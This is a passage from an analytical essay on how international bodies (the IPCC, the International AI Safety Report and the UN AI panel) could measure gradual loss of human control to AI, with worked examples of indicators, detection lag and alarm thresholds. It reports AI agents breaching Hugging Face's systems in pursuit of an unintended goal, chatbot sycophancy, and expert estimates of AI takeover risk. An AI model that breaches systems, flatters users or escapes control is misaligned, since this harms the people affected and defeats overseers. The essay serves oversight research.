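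Conclusions about gradual disempowerment combine several such claims. For example, software may decide more cases, reviewers may catch fewer of its mistakes, and offices may lose the ability to do the work without it. If these claims are independent and each has a two-thirds chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 30%. In the IPCC's terms, each claim would be "likely" but the combination "unlikely". The claims probably aren't independent, because people who hand over more work also get less practice. The chance that all three are true would then be higher than 30%. Assessors would need to rate the combined conclusion as well as its parts.

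In the last stage, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The authors attend to make sure the wording still matches the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole. Delegates can still leave material out, and in 2014 they removed figures that broke down emissions by countries' income group from the summary on cutting emissions, although the full report kept this material. A summary that ranked countries by how much influence their people had lost would probably meet similar resistance. The main benefit of this slow procedure is that a government cannot easily dismiss a sentence it has approved.

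### Who takes the measurements

The IPCC reviews research and collects no climate data of its own. It relies on weather services, space agencies and university laboratories, many of which were collecting data long before the IPCC existed. Charles David Keeling began the best-known record of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, in 1958, so the first IPCC report, in 1990, could draw on more than 30 years of measurements from the same place. No comparable record exists for people's influence over decisions.

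The IPCC helps countries count their emissions through a separate task force, which writes the methods that governments use for their national greenhouse gas inventories. In the simplest method for methane from cattle, a country multiplies the number of animals by a standard emission factor. Each government does its own counting, but the shared method makes the results comparable. The decision automation share needs similar common rules on which decisions to count and what to do when records are missing. Neither of the AI bodies has such a task force.

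### From an "IPCC for AI" to two separate bodies

In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI inspired by the IPCC. It became the Global Partnership on AI, which focused on projects rather than regular assessments. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC.

The idea also developed within the UN. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, traces the UN Scientific Panel to a 2020 plan for digital cooperation. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, a high-level advisory body later spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI, and concluded that these discussions needed a basis in scientific fact. The body recommended an expert group modelled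 on the IPCC, as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported. The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025. Both critics and supporters soon called it an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025).

By then, the International AI Safety Report was already under way. Governments had asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government's website hosts an interim version, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, after two shorter updates in late 2025.

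A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition. They and Bengio had full control over its content and made no specific policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The countries listed as nominating members include China but not the United States. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the draft.

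The UN Scientific Panel has a more formal link to governments, because the General Assembly appointed its 40 members. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They document where scientists agree and disagree, and are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

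| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Authors | Hundreds of experts, mostly new for each report | More than 30 writers, led by a chair | 40 members with three-year terms |
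| Role of governments | Approve the outline, comment on drafts and approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on the draft | Appoint the members and discuss their findings |
| Cycle | Six to seven years | About a year | One year |
| Output | Several long reports with summaries, and a synthesis | One long report, with shorter updates | An annual report, with thematic briefs |

The opposition of the United States matters because companies develop much of the world's AI there. According to the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. Two American researchers sit on the Panel, but it cannot require American companies to share their data, which only a government could do.

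The exclusion of military uses also leaves a gap. The Panel could examine AI in police forces and tax offices but not AI that replaces soldiers, even though a state's need for soldiers is one source of people's influence over the state.

The two AI bodies also overlap. Besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advise the Safety Report and sit on the UN Panel, and the Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its findings. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent teams.

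### What they have found about slow loss of control

The 2026 Safety Report covers loss of control and human autonomy in separate chapters. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction of AI systems, and place human autonomy and labour markets under "systemic risks", which come from widespread use. They describe autonomy as people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, and cite early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. They also report that tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and that a small share of these users show signs of increased loneliness and less social contact.

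These findings are about individuals. Members of a parliament could think carefully for themselves but still leave the drafting of laws to software because they lack the time. Their loss of influence would be hard to place in this scheme, since the software has not malfunctioned and nobody's critical thinking has declined. The team knew the wider argument well. Its writers included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, as well as Tom Davidson and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt parts of it.

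The second edition is also narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN Panel, which has a broader mandate. Much of the work on how AI changes institutions therefore falls to the Panel.

The Panel's preliminary report finds that nobody has yet turned human oversight of AI agents into a measurable requirement, with concrete expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability. Seeded-error tests and switch-off exercises could provide measures of intervention and reversibility. Accountability would need a different measure, such as a record of who answers for each type of decision.

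The Panel also warns that placing a person at the end of a workflow, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It favours assigning people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, ethical judgement or a lot of context, and to tasks that cannot yet be checked automatically. An office that followed this advice might review fewer cases and still have better oversight. If officials stopped checking 9,000 routine renewals and spent the time on 1,000 disputed claims, the decision automation share could rise to 90% while people gained influence over the claims that most need judgement. This is another reason to publish the share separately for each class of decision.

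The Panel concludes that the evidence on culture, human flourishing and autonomy provides snapshots, such as case studies and documented harms, but does not show how effects accumulate over time. It also finds that researchers poorly understand how individuals' use of AI changes society as a whole. Studies of offices also provide only snapshots. If one study found that Danish officials overruled 5% of AI recommendations in 2024, and another found that Canadian officials overruled 2% in 2026, the results would not show whether the rate had fallen in either country. More studies would not help much unless researchers repeated some of them in the same offices with the same method.

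The Panel expects AI's economic and social effects to remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and AI developers give them more access to data. It also cites a scenario of full automation in which labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once AI can do about 80% of tasks. In that scenario, labour's share could look fairly normal until most work had already been automated. This is only one of many scenarios, and the report's forecasts differ widely, but it is a good reason to measure which tasks people still do instead of waiting for wages to fall.

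The Panel also notes that countries can lose influence to other countries. A country that relies on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. Its citizens could take part in decisions as much as before but have fewer decisions to make.

### A brief about sudden loss

The Panel's first thematic brief, in September 2026, was about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the United Nations' press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident brought together, outside a laboratory, three conditions that researchers had long warned could jointly lead to loss of control. These are an AI system having a goal its developers did not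 want, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

The Panel finds that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can reliably control more capable ones. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety either. In its view, the immediate lesson is about the neglect of basic cybersecurity. It suggests adapting methods from aviation and medicine, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

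All of this concerns sudden loss of control. The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The hospital that could read only 30% of its scans without AI would not meet this definition, because its managers can switch the AI off at any time, even though most scans would then go unread.

The incident also had a date, a victim and a known group of agents, so the Panel had an occasion to write a brief and people could investigate what had happened. A gradual loss of control would provide no such occasion. A body that responds to events could publish several good briefs while the share of decisions made by people fell every year. To notice the fall, the Panel would need to examine the same figures on a fixed schedule.

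Some of the briefs it is considering could help, including one on AI in legal and judicial systems, one on financial markets, and one on whether instruments for governing AI work. Courts would be a particularly good subject because they keep detailed records and make high-stakes decisions.

### Neither body has indicators of human control

As of early December 2026, neither body had adopted a set of indicators for human control over AI. The data series they use mostly describe what AI can do. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI charts an Epoch AI index that combines about 40 benchmarks, and METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Both series exist because independent organisations repeated the same kind of measurement as new models came out. The Panel could chart human influence in the same way if somebody supplied the data.

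Even the number of people who use AI is hard to compare from one report to the next. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In July, the Panel put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. The difference between these figures is not a reliable measure of growth, because the first is a minimum and the two may cover different products. The Panel notes that no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms. Experts can't yet count users consistently, so they are a long way from doing so for decisions.

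A third international document, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), sets out research that could fill some of these gaps. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and updates a 2025 version, which called for better ways to measure AI's impact, precise and repeatable measurements, and research on assessing the risk of losing control. The 2026 version takes account of the growing use of autonomous agents. It is a research agenda, so it can encourage people to fund and develop measurements, but it doesn't commit any country to collecting them.

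The UN Panel has a clearer way to start reporting indicators, because it has offered to take on new tasks from member states. They could ask it to choose five or six measures of human control and report on them every year. Its mandate is to review existing research, so statistical offices and auditors would still have to collect the data. Most entries might read "no data" in the first year, but the report would still be useful because each government would see its own blank entries beside other countries' figures.

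### Governments, companies and independence

The Panel's critics disagree about how close it should be to governments. Oweke describes a trade-off in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Governments are more likely to accept findings from a body that responds to their priorities, and may ignore the findings if they are not involved at all. But scientists need the freedom to report unwelcome evidence, and the findings lose credibility if governments are too involved.

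Oweke previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a greater role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators settled on a vague resolution that left out the Panel's rules of procedure, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write them. In the IPCC, member governments decide the rules on conflicts of interest, reviews and approval.

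This freedom is useful for assessing gradual disempowerment. A government that has automated its ministries has a reason to delete a sentence about the consequences. It could try to do so under the IPCC's procedure, but not under the UN Panel's. However, the Panel would still depend on governments for much of the information it needs, and a government could decline to supply the figures behind such a sentence.

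Critics also question the Panel's independence from companies and donors. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the Panel does not explain how it chose its topics or settled disagreements. It names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding, and it publishes no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this proves improper influence. They want the Panel to publish its methods and members' interests, and to set up a committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict of interest.

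Oweke counts four Panel members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (September 2026), Ahmed reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that sells AI to governments has an obvious interest in how a panel defines excessive dependence on AI. Readers therefore need to know who helped write the definition, even though such ties don't make a finding wrong.

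The UN has answered part of this criticism by stating that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content. The Panel had only about three months from its first meeting to produce the preliminary report, so some procedures may be missing for lack of time. That explanation will be weaker if they are still missing for the annual report due in 2027.

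Tucker and colleagues also accuse the Panel of smoothing over disagreement, which is only partly fair. The preliminary report does present conflicting evidence, such as a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI and effects close to zero in Denmark. But it omits where the Panel's own members disagreed, describing a broad consensus and adding that no member has to endorse every point. Informed researchers disagree about whether gradual disempowerment is a real threat, so readers would need to know how many members dissented on it. The IPCC's confidence terms would help, and Tucker and colleagues recommend something similar.

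One proposal lies between government approval and complete separation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that experts draft the annual report and that a separate advisory council be able to review it and add footnotes. If governments sat on that council, they could dispute a figure in a footnote but could not remove it. This would suit comparisons between countries, because a government often knows of a real flaw in its own data, and a footnote would let readers weigh the objection.

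### Who is responsible for what AI does

Another criticism concerns the Panel's definition of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares it with earlier official definitions. In 2019, the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", but it dropped those words in 2023. The EU's AI Act still describes AI systems as "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. The Panel's definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and does not mention designers or objectives.

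Salvaggio, a researcher in AI and the humanities, argues that this makes AI look like something that came from nowhere. For example, the Panel writes that chatbots have developed sycophancy, a habit of excessive flattery. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened the habit through training and then released the chatbots. Policymakers who read the Panel's version might try to restrain chatbots when they should question the companies.

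The wording of a definition can also affect statistics on human influence. Suppose a benefits office's software begins to refuse more claims. The minister may have ordered a stricter standard, in which case the minister's influence is intact or has grown. The supplier may have changed the model, which would shift influence to a company. Or the model may have picked up a pattern that nobody intended. A count of "decisions made by AI" would be the same in all three cases. Offices could distinguish them by recording who set the software's objective and who approved its latest change.

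The Panel recognises human responsibility more than its definition suggests. It identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm from AI that persuades people. It also observes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new models. Salvaggio acknowledges the first point but thinks the rest of the report undermines it.

A definition that required human-defined objectives might exclude a system that pursued a goal nobody had chosen. The Panel warns in its September brief that current training methods can produce such goals. Salvaggio attributes this kind of behaviour to developers' choices. The two views are compatible, since a company can be responsible for a goal it did not intend.

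### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Salvaggio would like the Panel to learn from the IPCC's work on attribution, which traces global warming to human activity. Climate scientists do this partly by running models with and without human emissions, and only the runs that include emissions reproduce the observed warming. Nobody has a model of society good enough to simulate the past ten years of a country's politics without AI. Comparisons between towns that adopted AI early and late may not apply to a whole country. A panel might therefore establish that people were losing influence well before it could establish that AI was the cause.

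Analysts can add up national emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but automated decisions differ too much in their stakes for a worldwide count of them to mean much.

The most serious difference is who holds the evidence. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without oil companies' cooperation, but much of the evidence on AI is held by the companies that develop it and the organisations that use it. The Panel reports that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues add that the Panel's claims about AI capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them.

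The United Nations University (2025) argues that bodies for reaching scientific consensus can help countries with new technologies only if they are well structured and fit for purpose. To assess gradual disempowerment, such a body would need a right to obtain data, which the IPCC has never needed to the same extent. Without that right, a company or ministry could keep an unwelcome finding out of an assessment by not answering a request for data.

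## How long these processes take and how fast AI changes

Even a panel with a right to data would need time to set up the measurements and to produce each new figure. The EU publishes its first estimate of GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends, which is possible only because countries spent decades agreeing on what GDP is and how to calculate it. No country has done comparable work to define and measure human influence over decisions.

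### The climate panel's lengthening cycles

The IPCC finished its first report quickly. The panel first met in November 1988, agreed on a timetable seven months later and completed the report by August 1990. Each completed cycle since then has taken longer than the one before, according to the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the panel's timetable:

| Cycle | Start | Time to agree a timetable | Final synthesis report | Total length |
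|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | 7 months | August 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | February 1992 | 1 year 4 months | December 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
| Third | September 1997 | 1 year 1 month | September 2001 | 4 years |
| Fourth | April 2002 | 1 year 8 months | November 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | April 2008 | 1 year 5 months | November 2014 | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | October 2015 | 1 year 11 months | March 2023 | 7 years 5 months |
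| Seventh | July 2023 | Over 3 years so far | Planned for 2029 | About 6 years |

The pandemic and an unusually large number of reports slowed the sixth cycle. The current delay is political. Dozens of countries want all three main reports by late 2028, when governments will conclude a "global stocktake", a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come later. They argue that developing countries need more time to review the drafts. Kenya's representative adds that researchers in those countries need time to publish work that the reports could cite. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees clear obstruction but thinks some of the points about inclusion are legitimate.

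Four timetables for the IPCC's three reports were still under discussion in October 2026, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). The fastest would deliver the last report in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. The stocktake falls within this ten-month gap, which governments have been arguing over for nearly three years.

Scientists have kept drafting, but the dispute has spread to the budget because some countries object to spending plans that favour a particular timetable. In early December 2026, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the panel's chair called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on those talks. They put off the timetable again, until a meeting in Singapore in March.

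The December talks took place online, which made them quick to arrange but harder for some countries to join. More than 30 African countries had warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to take part. An AI panel that relied on online meetings to save time could lose the same countries, many of which already have the least data.

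### Twenty-one months to a first UN report

The UN Scientific Panel released its preliminary report about 21 months after governments committed to creating it, the same length as the IPCC's first cycle. Governments made that commitment in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024. After negotiations and consultations (Onmanorama, 2026), the General Assembly established the Panel on 26 August 2025. The members' terms began on 12 February 2026, and they released the report on 1 July.

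Governments took eleven months to agree on the Panel and more than five months to appoint its members, who then wrote the report in less than five months. Now that the Panel exists, it can work faster. The Panel says its next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027. But the members' terms end in February 2029, and if the General Assembly again takes five months to choose members, it will have to start by September 2028 to avoid a gap.

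### Standards for national statistics

New statistical standards take longer, because every country has to put them into practice. The previous version of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for calculating GDP, dates from 2008, and the EU took until 2014 to switch to it. The UN Statistical Commission approved the current version in March 2025, and Klyuev and Tebrake note that the vote was unanimous despite growing geopolitical divisions. The UN hopes countries will adopt it in 2029 or 2030, but minutes from the UN Statistics Division describe those dates as "only guidelines".

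In slides on the new accounts, the IMF (2026) lists what affects the pace in each country: staff, computer systems, survey redesigns, budget cycles, changes of government and new laws. These have little to do with how difficult the subject is, so even a short questionnaire about automated decisions could face the same delays.

The 2025 accounts include a standard definition of AI and recommend that countries develop AI indicators, according to Dinero's *IMF introduces new economic standards to better measure digital assets*. They treat AI as a kind of computer software, and countries can report it separately. This will help economists measure investment in AI, but it won't help them measure who makes decisions.

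Developing indicators can take years when politicians choose goals before anyone knows how to measure them, as happened with the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty and health. Governments adopted the goals in September 2015. The UN Statistical Commission agreed on about 230 indicators in March 2016 as a starting point, and the General Assembly adopted the list in July 2017. At first, more than a third of the indicators had no agreed method. Statisticians took until 2020 to develop the missing methods or drop those indicators, and many countries still lack regular data for some of the others. The Commission completed its latest full review of the list in 2025, two-thirds of the way through the goals' 15-year period.

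A crisis can speed up the start of such work, but not necessarily the rest. In April 2009, a few months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the G20 asked the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board to identify gaps in financial data. By November they had made 20 recommendations, which became the G20 Data Gaps Initiative. But supervisors did not begin pooling data on the largest banks' exposures to one another until 2013, because they first had to agree on a common reporting form and on who could see the data, much of which was confidential. The initiative's first phase lasted until 2015 and its second until 2021, and the G20 approved a third in 2022. Gradual disempowerment might never cause a sudden crisis that prompts governments to begin such work.

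### Where the delay comes from

Once an indicator exists, each new figure still arrives late. Detection lag is the time between a change in the world and the moment when decision-makers see it in an indicator or report. It consists of the time needed for collection, publication and assessment, and the resulting decision takes more time again. A hypothetical yearly count of automated decisions could run as follows:

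| Step | What happens | Finished by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Offices report the decisions they made during 2026 | March 2027 | 9 months, counted from mid-2026 |
| Publication | Statisticians check the answers and release the figures | September 2027 | 6 months |
| Assessment | An international panel weighs the figures with other evidence | June 2028 | 9 months |
| Decision | Governments agree on a rule and bring it into force | June 2030 | 24 months |

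In this example, the figures are two years old when ministers read about them in the panel's report, and four years old when anything changes. Two years for the decision is optimistic. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its human oversight requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

### What a two-year-old figure means

The harm from a two-year delay depends on how fast the world is changing. Many technologies spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again towards the end. Suppose the automated share of important decisions follows such a curve, and the latest published figure is 10%.

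On the simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor every year. The odds here are the number of automated decisions for each decision that a person makes. They are 1 to 9 when the share is 10% and 9 to 1 when it is 90%, so they grow 81-fold between those two points. If that rise takes T years and the figures are L years old, then:

odds now = published odds × 81^(L/T)

Suppose AI's share of decisions rises from 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, to 90%. If the rise takes 20 years, the odds grow by a factor of 81^0.1, or about 1.55, in the first two years. They reach about 0.17 to 1, which is a share of 15%. If the rise takes four years, the odds grow ninefold in the first two years, and AI then makes half of the decisions.

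| Time to rise from 10% to 90% | True share if the figure is 3 months old | If it is 1 year old | If it is 2 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 11% | 12% | 15% |
| 10 years | 11% | 15% | 21% |
| 4 years | 13% | 25% | 50% |

If governments then needed two more years to put rules into effect, the share would reach 21% in the 20-year case and 90% in the four-year case.

Figures published late can still give some warning, because the change from one year to the next shows how fast the share is growing. If the latest figure is 10%, the previous year's would be about 8% in the 20-year case and under 4% in the four-year case. If each survey is accurate to within three points, the four-year case's rise of more than six points is too big to be survey error. Analysts could use that rise to estimate the current share instead of waiting two years for the published figure.

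This estimate assumes that the handover follows the curve, which real handovers may not do. A law or public resistance could stop the share at 30%. A ministry could change one setting in its software and automate a whole class of decisions overnight, and nobody could have predicted that change from the earlier figures.

### Why capability can grow faster than handover

AI's abilities are changing much faster than either curve. The July 2026 report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become roughly 11 to 64 times as long over a two-year detection lag.

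The usual measure of how long a task AI can handle counts tasks it completes with 50% reliability, with length defined as the time the task would take a person. That limit rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours during 2025, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. This does not forecast how quickly people will hand over control. A system that fails half the time can be very useful to a programmer who tests its code, but a court could not let it decide cases.

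A new AI ability changes an institution only after several steps. The Panel distinguishes the technology from access to it, its adoption in an organisation's work, its spread across sectors and countries, and its economic effects. Adoption requires skills, suitable data and new procedures, and high costs, uncertain returns or resistance from staff can delay it. A hospital that wanted AI to discharge patients would have to connect the AI to its records, retrain its nurses and settle who is liable for mistakes, and a better model would speed up few of these tasks.

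People can also hand decisions to systems that aren't very capable. Poland's job centres accepted almost every profile that a simple scoring algorithm produced. If AI's abilities grow much faster than its use, there will be many decisions that AI could make but doesn't yet. A budget cut or a competitor's success could then lead managers to hand over many of them at once.

Existing figures give a rough idea of how fast these processes move. The share of US firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in about eleven months. On an S-curve, that pace would take it from 10% to 90% in about nine years. At Anthropic, AI-led work rose from under 1% of research and development in February 2026 to about 26% in August, which implies a rise from 10% to 90% in about seven months. Neither figure measures important decisions that AI makes alone, since the first counts any use of AI and the second includes work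 that people supervise. But the gap between them suggests that no single reporting schedule would suit every sector, because two-year-old figures would still be informative about ordinary firms but nearly useless for tracking work inside an AI company.

### Whether yearly figures would arrive in time

The case for yearly figures depends on institutions changing slowly, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to limit how fast AI is adopted. Electricity spread slowly too, taking decades to reach most households. If institutions take 20 years to hand decisions over to AI, there is time to test a yearly statistic, dispute its first edition and change its definition, and the figures can still show the trend while people make most of the decisions.

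Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much less time. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and that he hoped governments would slow it down. Days later, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows. These are one expert's judgements, and no existing data series could confirm or refute them.

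If Christiano is right, most of these statistics would come too late. His three years end in November 2029, when countries are supposed to be adopting the new national accounts. On the timetable above, a yearly count that began with decisions made in 2027 would have produced two figures by then.

However, Christiano describes something different from gradual disempowerment. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions, and that people who wanted to stop them could not. That could start inside an AI company's data centre while every benefits office still had its full staff, so counting benefits decisions would not reveal it, whether the count was daily or yearly.

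His warning therefore strongly supports measuring AI companies first, but only weakly supports rushing out a global statistic on office decisions. AI companies show the fastest handover in the available data, and their decisions about training and deployment bear most directly on the risk he describes. For the rest of the economy, US figures on AI use fit a rise over about a decade better than one over three years, although the rise could speed up. Yearly figures would be useful at that pace, but only if collection begins soon.

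### Ways to shorten the delay

Panels can publish more often. The UN Panel's first thematic brief came out within months of the incident it examined, and the International AI Safety Report added short updates because AI was moving too fast for a yearly report. A brief covers only one subject, an update covers only what has changed, and both leave less time for outside review. They also speed up the assessment but not the data collection, so a brief written in a week would still rely on 15-month-old figures on automated decisions if those were the newest available.

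AI companies could supply data much sooner. In November, for example, OpenAI published its October 2026 figures on how often agents complete tasks. The UN Panel suggests that developers provide anonymised totals on how people use their systems, but notes that developers have no common standard for analysing this data while protecting privacy. Developers also cannot see how people use downloaded models. A government that relied on company data would get it sooner but would have to accept the companies' definitions, and a company could stop publishing when the figures became embarrassing. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring the same few totals every month and auditing a sample of them once a year.

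Rapid surveys are more independent, and the US Census Bureau already runs one every two weeks. They have to be short, so they are better for asking whether software rejects job applications than how well staff could cope without it. They also need large samples to be worth repeating so often. With 1,000 answers in each round, a share of about 10% has to rise by nearly three percentage points before the change exceeds the margin of error. That takes about three months if the share takes four years to rise from 10% to 90%, and about 15 months if it takes 20 years, so changes from one month to the next would mostly be noise.

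Adding questions to an existing survey saves the most set-up time, since the sample, staff and legal authority are already in place. But space is limited, and the survey may miss relevant respondents, as when a business survey leaves out ministries and hospitals. Moving quickly can also leave too little time for testing, as when the US Census Bureau switched its wording to "Super Intelligence" within weeks. Trying new wording on part of the sample first would take a few months longer but keep the results comparable over time.

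Governments could also start preserving evidence before they agree on what to count. Suppose large public offices kept a random sample of 1,000 decision records a year, including what the software recommended and what the official did. If countries agreed on a definition in 2029, statisticians could apply it to the records from 2027 and 2028 and have a trend immediately. The offices would be keeping personal data longer than usual, so the records would need strict protection. But this would cost much less than a new survey, and nobody can reconstruct deleted records.

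## From a moving indicator to a warning and a decision

Old records can show that an indicator has moved, but someone has to decide whether the change matters. If a benefits office's reviewers caught 60% of planted errors last year and 54% this year, the fall could be the start of a decline or just chance. Officials need to agree on a baseline and a threshold before the figures arrive. They also need to decide beforehand how much worse a missed decline is than a false alarm, and what to do when indicators conflict. If they wait until afterwards, anyone who dislikes the result can argue for a different threshold.

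### Baselines and thresholds

An indicator should be compared with a fixed baseline. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors in the first year, and that share falls by three percentage points a year. An alarm that sounds when the share drops five points below the previous year's level would never sound, even after ten years, when reviewers would catch only 30%. If the alarm used the first year's level instead, it would sound after two years.

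The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a country tests 100 offices, and review is getting worse in ten of them. A strict threshold flags five of the ten, plus two of the other 90. A loose one flags nine of the ten, plus 18 of the other 90. The loose threshold avoids four misses but adds 16 false alarms, so it is better if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm might lead to one extra audit, while a miss could let an office lose the last people who know how to do the work. That favours the loose threshold, unless there are so many false alarms that officials start to ignore them.

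In ordinary statistical practice, researchers usually fix the risk of a false alarm at 5% and pay less attention to the risk of a miss. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, call this perilous for disasters because it implies that failing to predict one is better than raising a false alarm.

The threshold also has to leave time to act. Suppose an office decides that reviewers must never catch fewer than 40% of serious errors. If the detection rate falls by five percentage points a year, the figures are a year old and a remedy takes two years, the office has to raise the alarm when the reported rate reaches 55%. If the figures took longer to arrive or the rate fell faster, the office might have to raise the alarm as soon as it started measuring.

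Nobody knows where such a floor should be for a whole society, so early thresholds will be partly guesswork. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* includes among its open research priorities finding the points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which California's governor requested, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends a way to revise both their values and the metrics behind them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) goes further and proposes thresholds that are designed to move. It borrows from Basel III, the international rules on banks' safety buffers, and would tighten requirements on AI developers whenever capabilities surge.

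### When indicators disagree

Suppose an office has five indicators. Each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real decline, and their errors are independent.

| Alarm sounds if | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a real decline |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator crosses its threshold | 23% | Over 99% |
| At least two do | 2% | 99% |
| All five do | Almost zero | 33% |

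Real indicators are rarely independent, so requiring two of them to move is less reliable than it looks. One software update could move all five at once. Counting indicators also assumes that they are equally relevant. *Time scale of resilience loss*, a study of water quality, points out that most measurable variables in a lake have little to do with the change that matters, so an analyst who tracks many of them can get conflicting impressions. It is better to combine indicators according to what each one measures.

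For example, suppose a benefits office automates more of its claims, and its officials overrule the software less often in the claims they still review. This could happen in two ways:

| | Year 1 | Year 2, detection steady | Year 2, detection falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims decided without an official | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Override rate | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Planted errors caught | 60% | 60% | 30% |
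| Software's error rate in reviewed claims | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Reviewed claims with an error that gets through | 2% | 1% | 3.5% |

In both versions of the second year, officials rightly overrule 1.5% of recommendations and wrongly overrule 0.5%, so even an audit of the overrides would find no difference. If detection is steady, the software has improved and officials have fewer mistakes to correct, so the office could reasonably continue. If detection has halved, the software is as fallible as before and officials are missing most of its mistakes, so the office should stop automating claims and find out why.

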